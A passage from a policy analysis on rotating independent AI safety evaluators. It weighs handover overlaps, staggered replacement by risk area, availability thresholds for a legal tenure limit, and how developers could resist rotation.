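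In the model, a newcomer that has spent a year alongside the old evaluator starts with the discovery rate of an evaluator in its second year, but also with a year's familiarity, which slightly lowers its reporting rate. An equally good successor averages a quality of 0.689 over a six-year term, compared with 0.673 without the overlap. The overlap makes up for inexperience but not for a lack of skill. A weaker successor's average rises only from 0.509 to 0.520, while the first evaluator would still have managed 0.664 in its seventh year.

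One extra evaluator-year every six years adds about 17 per cent to the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that audits at their two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. If an audit cost $3 million a year, the overlap would add an average of $500,000 a year.

An overlap can also increase the number of evaluators needed. With a four-year term and a four-year cooling-off period, two organisations could take turns if their terms didn't overlap. With an overlap, the first would have to return in year eight to work beside the second, before its cooling-off period had ended. The developer would need a third organisation or a shorter cooling-off period.

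The new evaluator may pick up the old one's opinions along with its knowledge. ESMA rejected handover files for rating agencies partly for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to hand over the facts at the start and the conclusions only after the new evaluator has written its own first assessment. Confidentiality also limits what can be handed over, because much of what an evaluator knows belongs to the developer. A developer that wanted to keep its old evaluator could make the change look like a failure by refusing to let the old evaluator share much.

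### One risk area at a time

Developers already use different specialists to test for different risks, so they could replace one specialist at a time while the others stay. With four specialists and one replacement every two years, each would serve for eight years.

Anthropic is moving towards an arrangement that might allow this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

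Staggering the changes of evaluator makes them less disruptive but does not increase the number of qualified replacements. There must still be a second competent specialist to take over the biology testing, whether or not the hacking evaluator leaves in the same year.

Alignment may be the first area with a real choice of evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) assigns alignment assessments, among other work, to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. This overlaps with METR's work. But replacing METR with Accenture would reduce one threat and increase another, because METR takes no funding from frontier developers, whereas Anthropic pays Accenture. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

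An easier form of rotation is for existing evaluators to swap areas. The organisation that examines how a developer monitors its agents could exchange jobs with the one that examines alignment. Each would take a fresh look at the other's work, and the developer would not need to bring in anyone new. This could work for related subjects, but SecureBio could not swap with Irregular, because expertise in biology is little use for testing how well a model can hack. Both organisations would also keep working with the developer, so they would keep their friendships there and still depend on it for access.

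Some problems span several areas, as the Hugging Face incident did with containment, hacking and monitoring. A newcomer might wrongly assume that a more experienced evaluator was covering part of such a problem. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for finding these gaps, but if the lead never changes, the most important relationship with the developer stays the same. A joint audit would let two evaluators in the same area check each other's work without requiring either to leave.

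### A limit that waits for enough evaluators

Lawmakers could also adopt a firm limit now but let it take effect in each area only when enough qualified evaluators exist. The EU's rule for re-securitisations did nearly the opposite by exempting lenders that already used several rating agencies.

The minimum from the headcount formula is too low for the threshold, because it assumes that every evaluator is available. Suppose that each possible successor has a 70 per cent chance of being willing, properly staffed and free of conflicts when a change is due. With n possible successors:

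chance that at least one is available = 1 − 0.3ⁿ

This gives a 70 per cent chance with one possible successor, 91 per cent with two and 97 per cent with three. A developer that wants at least two candidates, as EU audit rules require, has a 92 per cent chance of getting them if there are four possible successors. A sensible threshold is therefore four or five evaluators in each area, including the current one. That may be too few, since a shortage of biologists would affect all the biology evaluators at once.

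American states are starting to draw up lists that could be used to count qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law under which AI auditors must register by 2029, and a Connecticut pilot that will approve up to five verification organisations. But such a count could overstate how many organisations can do a particular kind of test. Five firms that are good at checking paperwork would meet a threshold of five even if only one organisation could test a model's knowledge of virology. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators only for defined categories of work, which would reduce this problem.

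A "qualified" successor also has to be nearly as good as the current evaluator. In the model, if the successor was only a tenth worse at discovering problems, a change was not worthwhile until year 11. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use, some of them hidden in routine work. A regulator could also plant known flaws in a test system and count how many each evaluator finds. That would measure discovery directly, which nobody has managed to do for financial auditors.

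Developers might be able to keep the limit from taking effect. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. If evaluators need experience inside a developer to qualify, a group of developers that like their current evaluators can keep others from qualifying by refusing them access. Basing the count on planted flaws would make this harder.

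Money alone may not add many independent evaluators either. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which could pay to train many people. But if most of them work for Accenture, the number of independent evaluation organizations rises by only one.

Until the limit takes effect, it costs almost nothing but probably has little effect. Spanish auditors did not become noticeably stricter under a limit that was several years away, and a limit with no date is unlikely to have more effect.

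The law would also have to specify when tenure begins. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its team moved in. If only the years after the threshold count, an evaluator could serve for ten years before a six-year limit starts. If earlier years count, as they did in South Korea, several developers might have to replace their evaluators at once, and four or five organisations might not be enough. Lawmakers could avoid this by spreading out the first deadlines, starting with the longest-serving evaluators. The EU's audit reform instead made some auditors with shorter tenures leave first.
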